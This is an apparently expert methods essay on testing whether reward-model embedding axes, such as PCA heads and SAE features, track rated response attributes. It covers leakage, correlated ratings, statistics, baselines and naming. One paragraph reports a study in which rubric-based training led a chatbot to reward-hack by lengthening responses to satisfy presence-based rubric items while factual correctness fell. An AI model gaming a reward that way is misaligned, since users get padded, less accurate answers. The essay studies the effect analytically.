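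The ratings must also be new to the reward model that supplies the embeddings. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, two datasets for training reward models, both include data from HelpSteer2. A reward model trained on either has learned to separate HelpSteer2's preferred responses from the others, so its embedding may follow helpfulness more closely on HelpSteer2 than on new text. The 550,000 pairs of Luo and colleagues include UltraFeedback, and the collection's name, "mixture2 and safe pku", suggests that they also include PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset would be a fair test of axes found from those pairs. Huo and colleagues reduce this risk by testing on the original validation splits, which developers usually leave out of training.

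Finally, the analyst can't use the same ratings to pick an axis and to report how well it does. Luo and colleagues reported the best of 100 heads for each RPR category. With 80 pairs, the accuracy of a head that guesses at random has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so the best of 100 such heads would score about 64%, or 2.5 standard errors above 50%. The best heads on Gemma-2B scored between 80% and 96%, so luck doesn't explain them, but they would probably do somewhat worse on new pairs. The analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the axis on half of the rated prompts and reporting its score on the other half.

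### Attributes that rise and fall together

Even properly held-out ratings may not distinguish one attribute from another. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the two HelpSteer datasets and how closely HelpSteer2's annotators agreed when rating it.

| | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
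| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 | – |

*Agreement is weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For helpfulness itself it is 0.79.*

In HelpSteer2, only 11% of the variance in helpfulness is independent of correctness, so an axis that follows one will appear to follow the other. The original HelpSteer has a similar problem. Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, 0.8525), and Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain only 73.0%.

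Verbosity is much easier to separate from helpfulness, particularly in HelpSteer2. In Open Assistant, an earlier dataset rated by volunteers, creativity and humour are also easier to separate from overall quality, with correlations of only 0.34 and −0.10. An analyst should compute the correlations among the remaining attributes, such as complexity and verbosity, before naming an axis after any of them.

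Some of the overlap comes from the annotators. People who like a response overall tend to rate its specific qualities higher too, which psychologists call the halo effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for it by showing crowdworkers some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Changing the prompt doesn't affect whether a response is true or contradicts itself, and the researchers had told the crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and contradictions in these responses, but their ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse.

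Confident writing had a similar effect. The team used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, and checked some of the responses for errors. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive responses. They reported more errors in hesitant responses than in ordinary ones, although the team found fewer, apparently because hesitant responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Separate groups rated assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The models date from 2023, but the bias is in the readers, so using newer models wouldn't necessarily remove it. An axis for confident tone could therefore match ratings of correctness even if it doesn't track factual accuracy.

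The wording of rating questions can make the ratings depend on length. Developers now often grade responses against a rubric, a checklist written for one prompt, and have a language model decide which items a response satisfies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated items that ask for something to be present, such as three symptoms or a disclaimer, from items that ask for the absence of errors or unwanted content. They tracked responses to 500 medical prompts through eight stages of training a chatbot on such rubrics, during which the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When they compared only responses to the same prompt, length had a correlation of 0.525 with the share of presence-based items satisfied and −0.005 with the share of absence-based items satisfied.

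Length and the satisfaction of presence-based items both rose during training. This correlation doesn't prove that the extra length satisfied the items, but it could have, since a response that mentions more things will match more items that ask for a mention. Judges who didn't see the rubric rated the final responses about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

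An axis that counted words could correlate with a rating built from presence-based items, whatever the rating is called. Including absence-based items helps guard against this. Four of PrincipleBench's seven questions are absence-based, covering incorrect information, repetition, irrelevant material, and awkward phrasing or formatting.

### Allowing for unreliable ratings

Annotators disagree, and random error in their ratings hides part of any real relationship. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that isn't random error. If the errors in two measurements are unrelated, then

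$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{axis}}\,R_{\text{rating}}}$$

where R stands for reliability. This shrinking of the correlation is called attenuation, and dividing by the square root reverses it. Suppose an axis has an observed correlation of 0.40 with a rating, and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the axis and 0.5 for the rating. The estimated true correlation is 0.40/√0.45, or about 0.60.

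A fixed axis always gives the same text the same score, so a reliability of 0.9 needs explaining. It could be the correlation between scores from two versions of the axis, each fitted to half the data. Correcting for it makes sense when studying the axis that an unlimited sample would produce. For this particular axis, the reliability is 1 and the corrected figure is 0.57.

The kappas in the table describe agreement between single annotators. Treated as the reliability κ of one annotator's rating, they give the reliability of an average over three annotators:

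$$R_3 = \frac{3\kappa}{1+2\kappa}$$

This comes to 0.92 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.78 for verbosity and 0.69 for coherence and complexity. These figures are probably too high for unfiltered data. Wang and colleagues had up to five annotators per response and kept the three who agreed most, then dropped the samples (about 10%) on which those three still disagreed too much about helpfulness. Dropping those samples raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.71 to 0.79.

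Differences between ratings are usually less reliable than the ratings themselves. If the ratings of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of c, the reliability of their difference is

$$R_{\text{diff}} = \frac{R-c}{1-c}$$

If each rating has a reliability of 0.78 and the two responses' ratings have a correlation of 0.4, the reliability of their difference falls to 0.63. Subtraction removes what the two responses have in common but keeps the errors in both ratings. This calculation assumes that those errors are unrelated, so it underestimates the reliability when the same lenient annotator scores both responses, because the leniency cancels out.

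The correction is misleading when the measurements share errors. If annotators give confident answers higher correctness ratings and the axis follows confidence, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further. HelpSteer2 shows signs of shared errors. If the errors were unrelated, two ratings that each have a reliability of 0.92 should not correlate above 0.92, even if they measured the same thing. The published correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943. The excess is small and kappa only approximates reliability, but a halo effect would produce this pattern, since the same annotators score both attributes.

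### Isolating one attribute

One way to separate correlated attributes is to use pairs of responses that differ in only one of them. The analyst keeps pairs in which the target rating differs by at least two points and every other rating differs by no more than, say, half a point. The analyst then measures how often the response with the higher target rating also scores higher on the axis.

This uses up data quickly. The table estimates how many of HelpSteer2's pairs would remain if the target were verbosity. It uses the published standard deviations and assumes that rating differences are normally distributed, that the two responses' ratings are independent, and that helpfulness and correctness are the only correlated attributes.

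| Requirement added | Share that passes | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10,681 |
| Verbosity differs by at least 2 | 6% | 660 |
| Helpfulness and correctness differ by at most 0.5 | 12% | 80 |
| Coherence and complexity differ by at most 0.5 | 16% | 13 |

The real number could be a few times higher, because most coherence ratings are near the maximum and so differ less than a normal distribution would imply. Still, with only 13 pairs, a PCA axis would have to rank at least 11 the same way to beat chance at the usual 5% level, since the axis can point either way. With 80 pairs, 50 would be enough, but then coherence or complexity might explain the result.

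The method fails outright for correctness. On the same assumptions, only about five pairs in HelpSteer2 would differ by two points in correctness and by at most half a point in helpfulness, even with no limits on the other attributes. The original HelpSteer has about 55,000 pairs, but each of its ratings comes from one annotator, and pairs that share a prompt aren't independent.

Selecting pairs with extreme rating differences also exaggerates those differences, because some pairs are selected only because of rating errors. If the reliability of the differences is 0.63, pairs with an observed gap of 2 points have a true gap of about 1.3 on average. These errors also mean that two responses with equal helpfulness ratings may not be equally helpful. An analyst who has the individual annotators' scores can select pairs using two annotators and measure the gaps in those pairs with the third.

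## Measuring agreement between an axis and a rated attribute

To test whether an axis tracks verbosity, an analyst takes each pair of responses and compares the difference in their scores on the axis with the difference in their verbosity ratings. The result is harder to interpret than to calculate, because comparing 100 axes with five attributes will produce some good matches by chance. Even a random direction can track an attribute fairly well, and more data won't remove that match.

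### Scoring pairs and fixing the sign

For pair i, let sᵢ = w·zᵢ be the score on the axis, and let dᵢ be the rating of response A minus the rating of response B. Using differences instead of single responses reduces confounding by the prompt. For example, programming prompts may get long responses and also occupy their own region of the embedding, so an axis that only detected programming would correlate with verbosity across single responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so taking the difference cancels most of this effect.

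Which response comes first is arbitrary, but the usual Pearson correlation depends on it, because swapping A and B in some pairs changes the averages that the formula subtracts. Counting every pair in both orders makes both averages zero and leaves

$$r = \frac{\sum_i s_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\,\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The sign of a PCA axis is arbitrary too. The analyst therefore divides the rated prompts into two halves, reverses w if r is negative on the first half, and reports r on the second half with the sign fixed. If the analyst used the same 84 pairs for both steps, an axis that ordered pairs at random would appear to agree with the raters on about 54% of them on average, because the analyst would reverse it whenever agreement fell below 50%. Each axis gets one sign for all attributes, because choosing a sign for each attribute would hide opposite relationships, such as an axis rising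 with verbosity and falling with coherence.

The confidence interval for r should come from resampling prompts, not pairs. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each one, recalculates r, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. The original HelpSteer needs this method because it has six overlapping pairs per prompt, and their sampling errors can be correlated. If the correlation between any two is 0.3, the variance of r is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 times what independent pairs would give, so the 55,000 pairs provide about as much information as 22,000 independent ones. HelpSteer2 has one pair per prompt, so resampling prompts is the same as resampling pairs.

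### What each statistic hides

Four common measures of agreement are Pearson's r, Spearman's correlation, pairwise accuracy and AUC. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of raw values. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response with the higher rating also scores higher on the axis. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If each pair is counted in both orders, the positive cases are those with the more verbose response first.

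The four can disagree badly. Here are six invented pairs, written so that response A is always the more verbose:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 | Pearson | Spearman | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | | | | |
| Axis X | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Axis Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 100% | 1.00 |

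Axis X ranks half the pairs incorrectly, yet it has the higher Pearson correlation, almost entirely because of pair 6. Axis Y ranks every pair correctly but gives its smallest scores to the pairs with the widest gaps. Spearman's correlation limits the influence of extreme pairs, but it is nearly the same for both axes. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so it depends on which pairs are in the test. The same axis will have a higher accuracy on a benchmark of stark contrasts than on one of near ties. Accuracy also has to exclude pairs with tied ratings, and the analyst should report how many were excluded.

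When scores and rating gaps are normally distributed, accuracy follows from the correlation:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an accuracy of 60%, 0.5 to 67%, 0.7 to 75% and 0.9 to 86%. An accuracy of 67% and a correlation of 0.5 can therefore describe the same axis, although the accuracy looks weaker.

AUC is usually higher than accuracy. If the axis scores, signed so that positive means agreement with the raters, are normally distributed, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to an AUC of 0.77. AUC can also be computed from yes/no labels on single responses, such as those in RLBFF, but it then compares responses to different prompts, which reintroduces the programming problem.

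I would report Pearson's r and accuracy together, with a scatter plot.

Together, the four statistics show whether the result depends on a few extreme pairs. Unreliable ratings lower all four, and none can distinguish verbosity from word count, so that requires a separate test for length.

### Reading rows and columns

With several axes and several attributes, the results form a table. The correlations below are invented, for four PCA axes and three HelpSteer2 attributes:

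| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Axis 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Axis 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Axis 4 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The row for axis 1 shows at most that the axis tracks helpfulness or correctness, and can't distinguish between them. The ratings for these two attributes have a correlation of 0.94. If the rating gaps are equally correlated, an axis that followed only helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.50, would still have a correlation of about 0.50 × 0.94 = 0.47 with correctness, close to the observed 0.48. The same argument applies to an axis that followed only correctness.

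The verbosity column has the opposite problem. None of axes 2, 3 and 4 follows verbosity closely, but PCA's axes have uncorrelated scores on the data that produced them, and nearly uncorrelated scores on similar data, so their squared correlations add up:

$$R^2 = 0.45^2 + 0.40^2 + 0.35^2 \approx 0.49$$

The best combination of the three axes has a correlation of 0.70 with verbosity. An analyst who looked only at the largest correlation would call axis 2 the verbosity axis and miss more than half of the variance in verbosity that the three axes explain. SAE features can overlap, so the analyst has to fit a regression on all of them instead of adding squared correlations.

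### The attribute results of Decomposed Reward Models

Luo and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of this kind for PCA axes. They scored the top 100 heads on RewardBench and the five RPR categories, and listed the best head in each category beside an ordinary reward model with one trained head.

| Category | Gemma-2B, best of 100 | Gemma-2B, single head | Llama3-8B, best of 100 | Llama3-8B, single head |
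|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench overall** | 0.735 (head_0) | 0.733 | 0.869 (head_0) | 0.862 |
| Chat | 0.950 (head_0) | 0.944 | 0.986 (head_0) | 0.983 |
| Hard chat | 0.660 (head_3) | 0.467 | 0.695 (head_3) | 0.684 |
| Safety | 0.745 (head_0, head_8) | 0.759 | 0.886 (head_0) | 0.868 |
| Reasoning | 0.821 (head_32) | 0.759 | 0.923 (head_0) | 0.912 |
| **RPR overall** | 0.735 (head_0) | 0.714 | 0.839 (head_0) | 0.853 |
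| User-friendliness | 0.798 (head_9, head_26) | 0.506 | 0.899 (head_10) | 0.719 |
| Narrative | 0.825 (head_12) | 0.662 | 0.912 (head_5) | 0.838 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.885 (head_12) | 0.817 | 0.981 (head_37) | 0.875 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 (head_34) | 0.881 | 0.964 (head_0) | 0.940 |
| Humour | 0.964 (head_9) | 0.690 | 0.952 (head_7, head_37) | 0.893 |

*Pairwise accuracy. Head numbers refer to different directions in the two models.*

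The humour result on Gemma-2B is the most striking. The scores are consistent with a test set of 84 pairs, of which head_9 ranked 81 correctly and the single head ranked 58 correctly. The 95% interval for head_9's accuracy is about 90% to 99%, but this does not adjust for the selection of head_9. User-friendliness and hard chat also show large gains on this model.

Other entries show little or no gain. The best overall score on RewardBench is 0.002 higher than the single head's. On Gemma-2B, the best of 100 heads ties with the single head on scientific rigour and does worse on safety. The gains on Llama3-8B are mostly smaller, and the single-head baseline differs between experiments. In the paper's later adaptation experiments, the single Llama head's score on scientific rigour rises from 0.940 to 0.964, which removes head_0's lead, while the single head's score on user-friendliness falls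 from 0.719 to 0.685.

Several heads score highest in more than one category. On Gemma-2B, head_12 scores highest for narrative and linguistic creativity, and head_9 for humour and user-friendliness. On Llama3-8B, head_0 scores highest in scientific rigour and every RewardBench category except hard chat, so it looks more like a measure of general quality than of rigour. Interpreting head_9 requires its accuracy in every category, including scientific rigour. An accuracy of 20% on scientific rigour would suggest that the axis runs from serious to playful, while 80% would suggest that it rewards any response that does what the prompt asked.

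When the team fitted a mixture of heads to each category, the weights for narrative correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and with those for linguistic creativity, so the three categories draw on much the same heads. The weights for scientific rigour correlated at −0.35 with those for narrative.

### The best of 100 coin flips

The best of 100 coin-flip axes with fixed signs would score about 0.64 on a test set of this size. If the analyst may also reverse each axis, there are in effect 200 chances, and the expected best score rises to 0.65.

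An axis that ranked pairs at random would get 81 or more of 84 right with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²¹. Multiplying that by 100 to account for the number of heads tested, or even by 100,000, still leaves it negligible. So head_9 certainly responds to something that differs between the funnier and the less funny responses.

The winning axis's score will fall much less on new pairs when the axes' true accuracies differ a lot, as they seem to for humour. Suppose 100 axes have true accuracies scattered around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measured on 84 pairs, the best will score about 0.69, but its true accuracy will be about 0.58 on average, because it probably won partly by luck. The drop matters more for close results, such as humour on Llama3-8B, where the best of 100 heads beat the single head by only five pairs.

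### Why random directions are a harder baseline

Coin flips are too easy a baseline for judging whether an axis agrees with a rated attribute. A random direction in the embedding is a harder baseline, because it is applied to the same difference vectors as the PCA axes, and those vectors vary much more in some directions than in others.

Suppose the first PCA axis accounts for 20% of the total variance and the rest is spread thinly over the other 2,047 dimensions. A random direction w has only a small component along the first axis, but that component strongly affects the score because the difference vectors vary so much along that axis. Half of all random directions will have an absolute correlation above 0.32 with the first axis, compared with about 0.015 if the variance were equal in all directions. The best of 100 random directions will have a correlation of about 0.78 with the first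 axis and will rank 79% of pairs the same way as that axis does. Using more test pairs would not change the 79%, although it would bring the best coin flip back towards 50%.

A random direction can agree strongly with any attribute that lies along a high-variance direction. The useful comparison is between the best PCA axis and the best of an equal number of random directions.

Luo and colleagues tested random heads only as mixtures. They drew heads with uniform or Gaussian weights, scaled each to length 1, and combined them the same way as the PCA heads, using five labelled examples per category for RPR and 15 for RewardBench.

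| Embedding model and benchmark | Single head | Random, uniform | Random, Gaussian | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model, RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Llama3-8B reward model, RPR | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Gemma-2B reward model, RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Llama3-8B reward model, RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruction-tuned, RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | – | 0.796 |
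| Gemma-2-9B instruction-tuned, RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | – | 0.830 |

PCA scored highest in every row, beating the better random mixture by about 0.05 on RPR with the two reward models. Results for single categories were more mixed. For humour on Gemma-2B, the single head scored 0.690, the uniform random mixture 0.907 and PCA 0.975, so most of the improvement over the single head didn't require PCA. For scientific rigour, the two mixtures tied at 0.907. For safety on RewardBench, the uniform random mixture beat PCA on both reward models, by 0.800 to 0.783 and by 0.903 to 0.885.

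PCA's lead is much larger on the instruction-tuned model, at 0.166 on RPR. Reward-model training may again be the reason, since even random directions would pick up preferences that it had built into the embedding. (The paper's text gives PCA's gains over the single head on this model as 7.8% and 26%. Those percentages match the comparison with random heads. Over the single head, the gains are 9.4% on RewardBench and 6.7% on RPR.)

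Uniform random heads did better than Gaussian ones by 0.077 on Gemma-2B, but Gaussian heads did better by 0.052 on Llama3-8B. These gaps are odd, because if the uniform weights were centred on zero, both recipes would produce almost the same distribution of directions in 2,048 dimensions. Either the uniform weights were not centred on zero, or the result depends heavily on which heads were drawn. The published standard deviations, mostly between 0.02 and 0.04 for these mixtures, describe variation across repeated draws of the labelled examples, so a firmer baseline would also redraw the random heads many times.

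None of this tests an individual axis. A mixture can do well on humour even if no single head in it follows humour, and the paper gives no scores for individual random heads, so we don't know how close the best of 100 would come to head_9's 0.964. PCA's advantage may also come from the subspace rather than the individual axes. The top 50 directions cover the part of the embedding where pairs differ most, but 50 random perpendicular directions within that part would cover it equally well. Comparing head_9 with random directions from that subspace would test whether it follows humour unusually well. If many of them reach 0.95 on humour, the subspace contains information about humour but PCA has not isolated it.

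### Correcting for many comparisons

A table of 100 axes and five attributes contains 500 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 25 of them would look significant even if no axis were related to any attribute.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0001. On 84 pairs, an axis needs 52 correct to pass a single two-sided test at 5% and 61 correct (73%) to pass at the corrected threshold. The correction keeps the chance of even one false match below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another, but it discards many real matches of moderate size.

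The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among those that the analyst accepts. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and accepts the first k. Take ten tests whose smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, with the rest above 0.2. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005 and only the first test passes. Under Benjamini–Hochberg the thresholds rise in steps of 0.005, so the first four pass and the fifth, at 0.030 against 0.025, doesn't. This is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist of axes. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, and a stricter version covers other cases.

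Permutation tests account for the overlap between axes and between attributes. For each prompt, the analyst reverses the sign of all the rating gaps with probability one half, for every attribute and every pair at once. This breaks any link between axes and ratings but keeps the attributes' correlations with one another. The analyst then recalculates the whole table, records its largest correlation, and repeats the process 1,000 times. A correlation in the original data is significant, after correcting for all the axes and attributes tested, if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

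When the signs are reversed at random, every direction matches the ratings only by chance, including the random directions. The permutation test can therefore show that an axis is related to humour, but not that it is more closely related than an arbitrary direction would be. To test that, the analyst runs a second simulation, keeping the ratings unchanged and replacing the 100 axes with 100 random directions. The analyst again does this 1,000 times and records the best match each time.

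Choosing axes on one half of the prompts and testing them on the other also allows a much milder correction for multiple tests. If the analyst carries forward only one axis and its sign for each attribute, five attributes require only five tests, and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. The second half has to stay unused until those tests, because an analyst who looks at it and then tries another axis has used it for selection.

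### What other label-free methods tested

Several related methods learn reward directions from the choices of many users, using a record of who made each choice but no attribute labels. Researchers have mostly evaluated these directions by how well they predict choices.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduce *LoRe*, which learns a small set of shared directions and each user's weights on them. They chose the number of directions, from 2 to 50, by cross-validation. On PRISM, the method predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a single reward. They compared it with other personalised reward models, but did not test it against random directions or compare the learned directions with rated attributes.

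LoRe's accuracy may depend on the set-up. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) re-ran LoRe on a smaller, fully fine-tuned language model, where it scored 60.0% on PRISM against 60.1% for a single reward, and 89.0% against 90.4% on simulated users with very diverse preferences. It kept a small lead on Reddit summaries, 61.3% against 59.5% with 100 training examples per user. Even high accuracy would not have shown what the directions measured, as the bracketed responses in LoRe's released code demonstrated. Comparing the directions with HelpSteer2 ratings would probably have exposed that error, because an axis that detects only brackets should match none of the rated attributes.

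*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a proper test because it used simulated users whose preferences were known. These users liked or disliked each of 13 features that a program can compute, such as length, the number of adverbs and the number of synonyms of words in the prompt. The model learned 32 features from the users' choices alone. With ten examples from each new user, it predicted 70.5% of choices, compared with 62.9% for a model that fitted personal weights to features learned without distinguishing users. With 90 examples, it reached 79.0%.

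These figures show that the 32 learned features contain useful information about the 13 real ones, but not whether any learned feature is a length feature. A table of one-to-one correlations might not settle that, because the learned features can be mixed freely without changing a prediction, so length could be fully present but spread over all 32. A better test would use all the learned features together to predict the difference in length on fresh pairs, and do the same for the other 12 real features.

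In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) also started from known attributes. They used GPT-4o to simulate 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes such as length, formality and humour, and learned reward directions from the simulated choices. GPT-4 then labelled each direction based on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness" closely resembled attributes used to make the data, and the team reports recovering some of the original axes. A label is weaker evidence than a correlation because it doesn't show how closely a direction tracks formality or what else it tracks. The team had also prompted a model to write each response with particular traits, so they could have correlated every direction with all seven attributes with little extra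 work.

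## Naming an axis with a written description and testing the name

Some axes will match none of the rated attributes. HelpSteer2 covers five attributes, so an axis that separates refusals from answers, or jokes from advice, may correlate only weakly with all of them. The analyst can then ask a language model to read high-scoring pairs and describe what they have in common. A language model can find a plausible common feature in almost any five pairs, so the analyst needs to test the description on pairs the model hasn't seen.

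### From five pairs to a tested description

Movva and colleagues draw five pairs at random from the top 5% of a feature's values and show them to GPT-5. They ask it for the one difference that all five pairs share, written as a short phrase about response A. For example, if only the B responses mention the environment, GPT-5 should write that A does not mention it. They tell it not to use comparatives such as "more" or vague qualities such as being helpful. They repeat this with different random draws to get five candidate descriptions for each feature.

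A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then reads 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active, meaning that its activation isn't zero. It judges each pair from the candidate description alone, answering +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the Pearson correlation between these answers and the feature's signed activations:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{corr}(s_i, a_i), \qquad a_i \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$$

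Here sᵢ is the activation for pair i and aᵢ is the judge's answer. The team keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity for each feature. With 32 features, five candidates per feature and 300 pairs, this requires 48,000 judgments per dataset. A feature stays in the analysis if its fidelity differs from zero at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for the number of features. Of the 32 features, 22 passed on LMArena and 31 passed on Community Alignment, the largest dataset.

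Fidelity may be low because the feature has no simple meaning, the first model missed the meaning, or the second applied a good description badly. A reversed description gives a negative correlation, which can also be significant in a two-sided test, so the analyst should check the sign as well as the p-value.

### Comparing the descriptions with people's reasons

Movva and colleagues checked their features against explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. They had not used these explanations to find or describe the features. For 5,000 random pairs, they asked GPT-5 whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. GPT-5 found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when they substituted four random inactive features. Every feature matched at least 32 explanations.

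The 33.3% shows how easily a broad description can match something by accident, so the 27-point gap is better evidence than the 60.4%. The check also ignores direction. Under the judge's instructions, a feature described as not discussing AI counts as a match if the annotator wrote that they liked the discussion of AI. The result therefore shows that the descriptions often identify subjects that mattered to annotators, but not that they get the direction right. The fidelity score is the evidence for the direction of the axis, and the regression on people's choices is the evidence for the direction of the preference.

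In one failure, an annotator praised a response as the most structured because the prompt had asked for a plot outline. The response gave each act a length in minutes, and its most active feature had a description about time management. That description may well be accurate, but it doesn't match the annotator's reason.

The team also asked three machine learning researchers from outside the project to rate 47 features as interpretable or not and as helpful or not. Each of the 47 features got an interpretable rating from at least two researchers, and 41 got a helpful rating from at least two. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the features had already passed the fidelity test and were among the ten strongest predictors of choices in their datasets. The researchers also judged interpretability by whether the phrase was clear and easy to apply to a response, so a completely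 wrong description could pass. Movva and colleagues call the exercise a basic "sniff test".

### Writing the names first

Another approach uses written principles instead of an axis, so there is no gap between an axis and its name. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a language model a preference pair and the recorded choice, then ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They cluster similar principles, keep one from each cluster, and have a model use each one to predict the choices in the dataset. They then drop principles relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs and rank the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones. The top-ranked principles form a "constitution", a list of rules that a model can follow when judging new pairs.

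These rules can help a model predict choices on new pairs. The team reversed all the choices in a set of human comparisons and derived a constitution from 65 of the reversed pairs. On 65 other reversed pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the choices with the constitution and 27% without it. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, also have a model propose concepts that separate chosen responses from rejected ones. When they gave model judges the concepts that explained human choices, the judges predicted those choices better.

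Movva and colleagues compared their SAE features with the principles produced by Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. For each dataset, they took the top ten features and the top ten principles and regressed the winner on each set separately, controlling for length. Of the 50 SAE features, 43 were significant predictors, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both sets went into the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. The principles tended to be general, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and they missed LMArena users' preference for headings and lists. PKU-SafeRLHF was the only dataset where the SAE features did not do better. Each method had eight significant predictors there in the separate regressions, and in the joint regression eight principles and four SAE features were significant.

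This comparison is stronger evidence for the features than for their names. The regression used a model's judgments of which response better fitted each principle, but for the SAE features it apparently used activations, which can predict choices even if the description is wrong. Comparing the names would require replacing the activations with judgments made from the descriptions. Inverse Constitutional AI also can't describe a difference that has no effect on choices, because it starts from the choices.

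### Why PCA axes are hard to name

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, ran nearly the same naming procedure on PCA axes and SAE features. They pooled 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, and asked three language models to choose the better response in each pair. Every method had to supply 32 features:

| Method | Features with a passing description | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
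|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on difference vectors | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE on difference vectors | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger SAE, 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PCA on a network trained on the choices | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SAE on a network trained on the choices | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

*AUC is for predicting each model's choices from all 32 features. Ranges cover the three models.*

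PCA and the SAE predicted the choices about equally well, but more than four times as many SAE features had a description that passed the test. The AUC includes features whose descriptions failed, so 28 of the 32 PCA axes could have contributed to the predictions without anyone being able to say what they measure.

Wedgwood and colleagues credit the SAE's advantage to sparsity, which makes sense. An SAE feature is zero in most pairs, and when it is active, only about three others are too. A PCA axis gives nearly every pair a nonzero score, and a high score can come from different combinations of differences. One pair might score high because response A is longer and more formal, and another because A is a little longer and far more cautious. The prompt also made PCA axes harder to name. Movva and colleagues wrote it for SAE features, and it states that the responses in every pair differ along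 a single axis, which is roughly true for a sparse feature but usually false for a PCA axis.

Features from networks trained on the choices were much better predictors but even harder to describe. Wedgwood and colleagues take the jump in AUC as a sign that the choices depend nonlinearly on the embeddings. But those networks also had the prompt's embedding and learned from the choices themselves, so nonlinearity may explain only part of the jump.

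The PCA heads of Luo and colleagues resemble both PCA rows, because they come from difference vectors in the embedding of a reward model that had already learned from preferences. If one in eight could be named, as in the first row, 50 directions would yield about six names. The number could be higher, since a reward model's embedding is much larger than the 32-unit layer that Wedgwood and colleagues analysed, and its first axis may be overall quality. Still, it is unlikely that all 100 heads could be given trustworthy labels.

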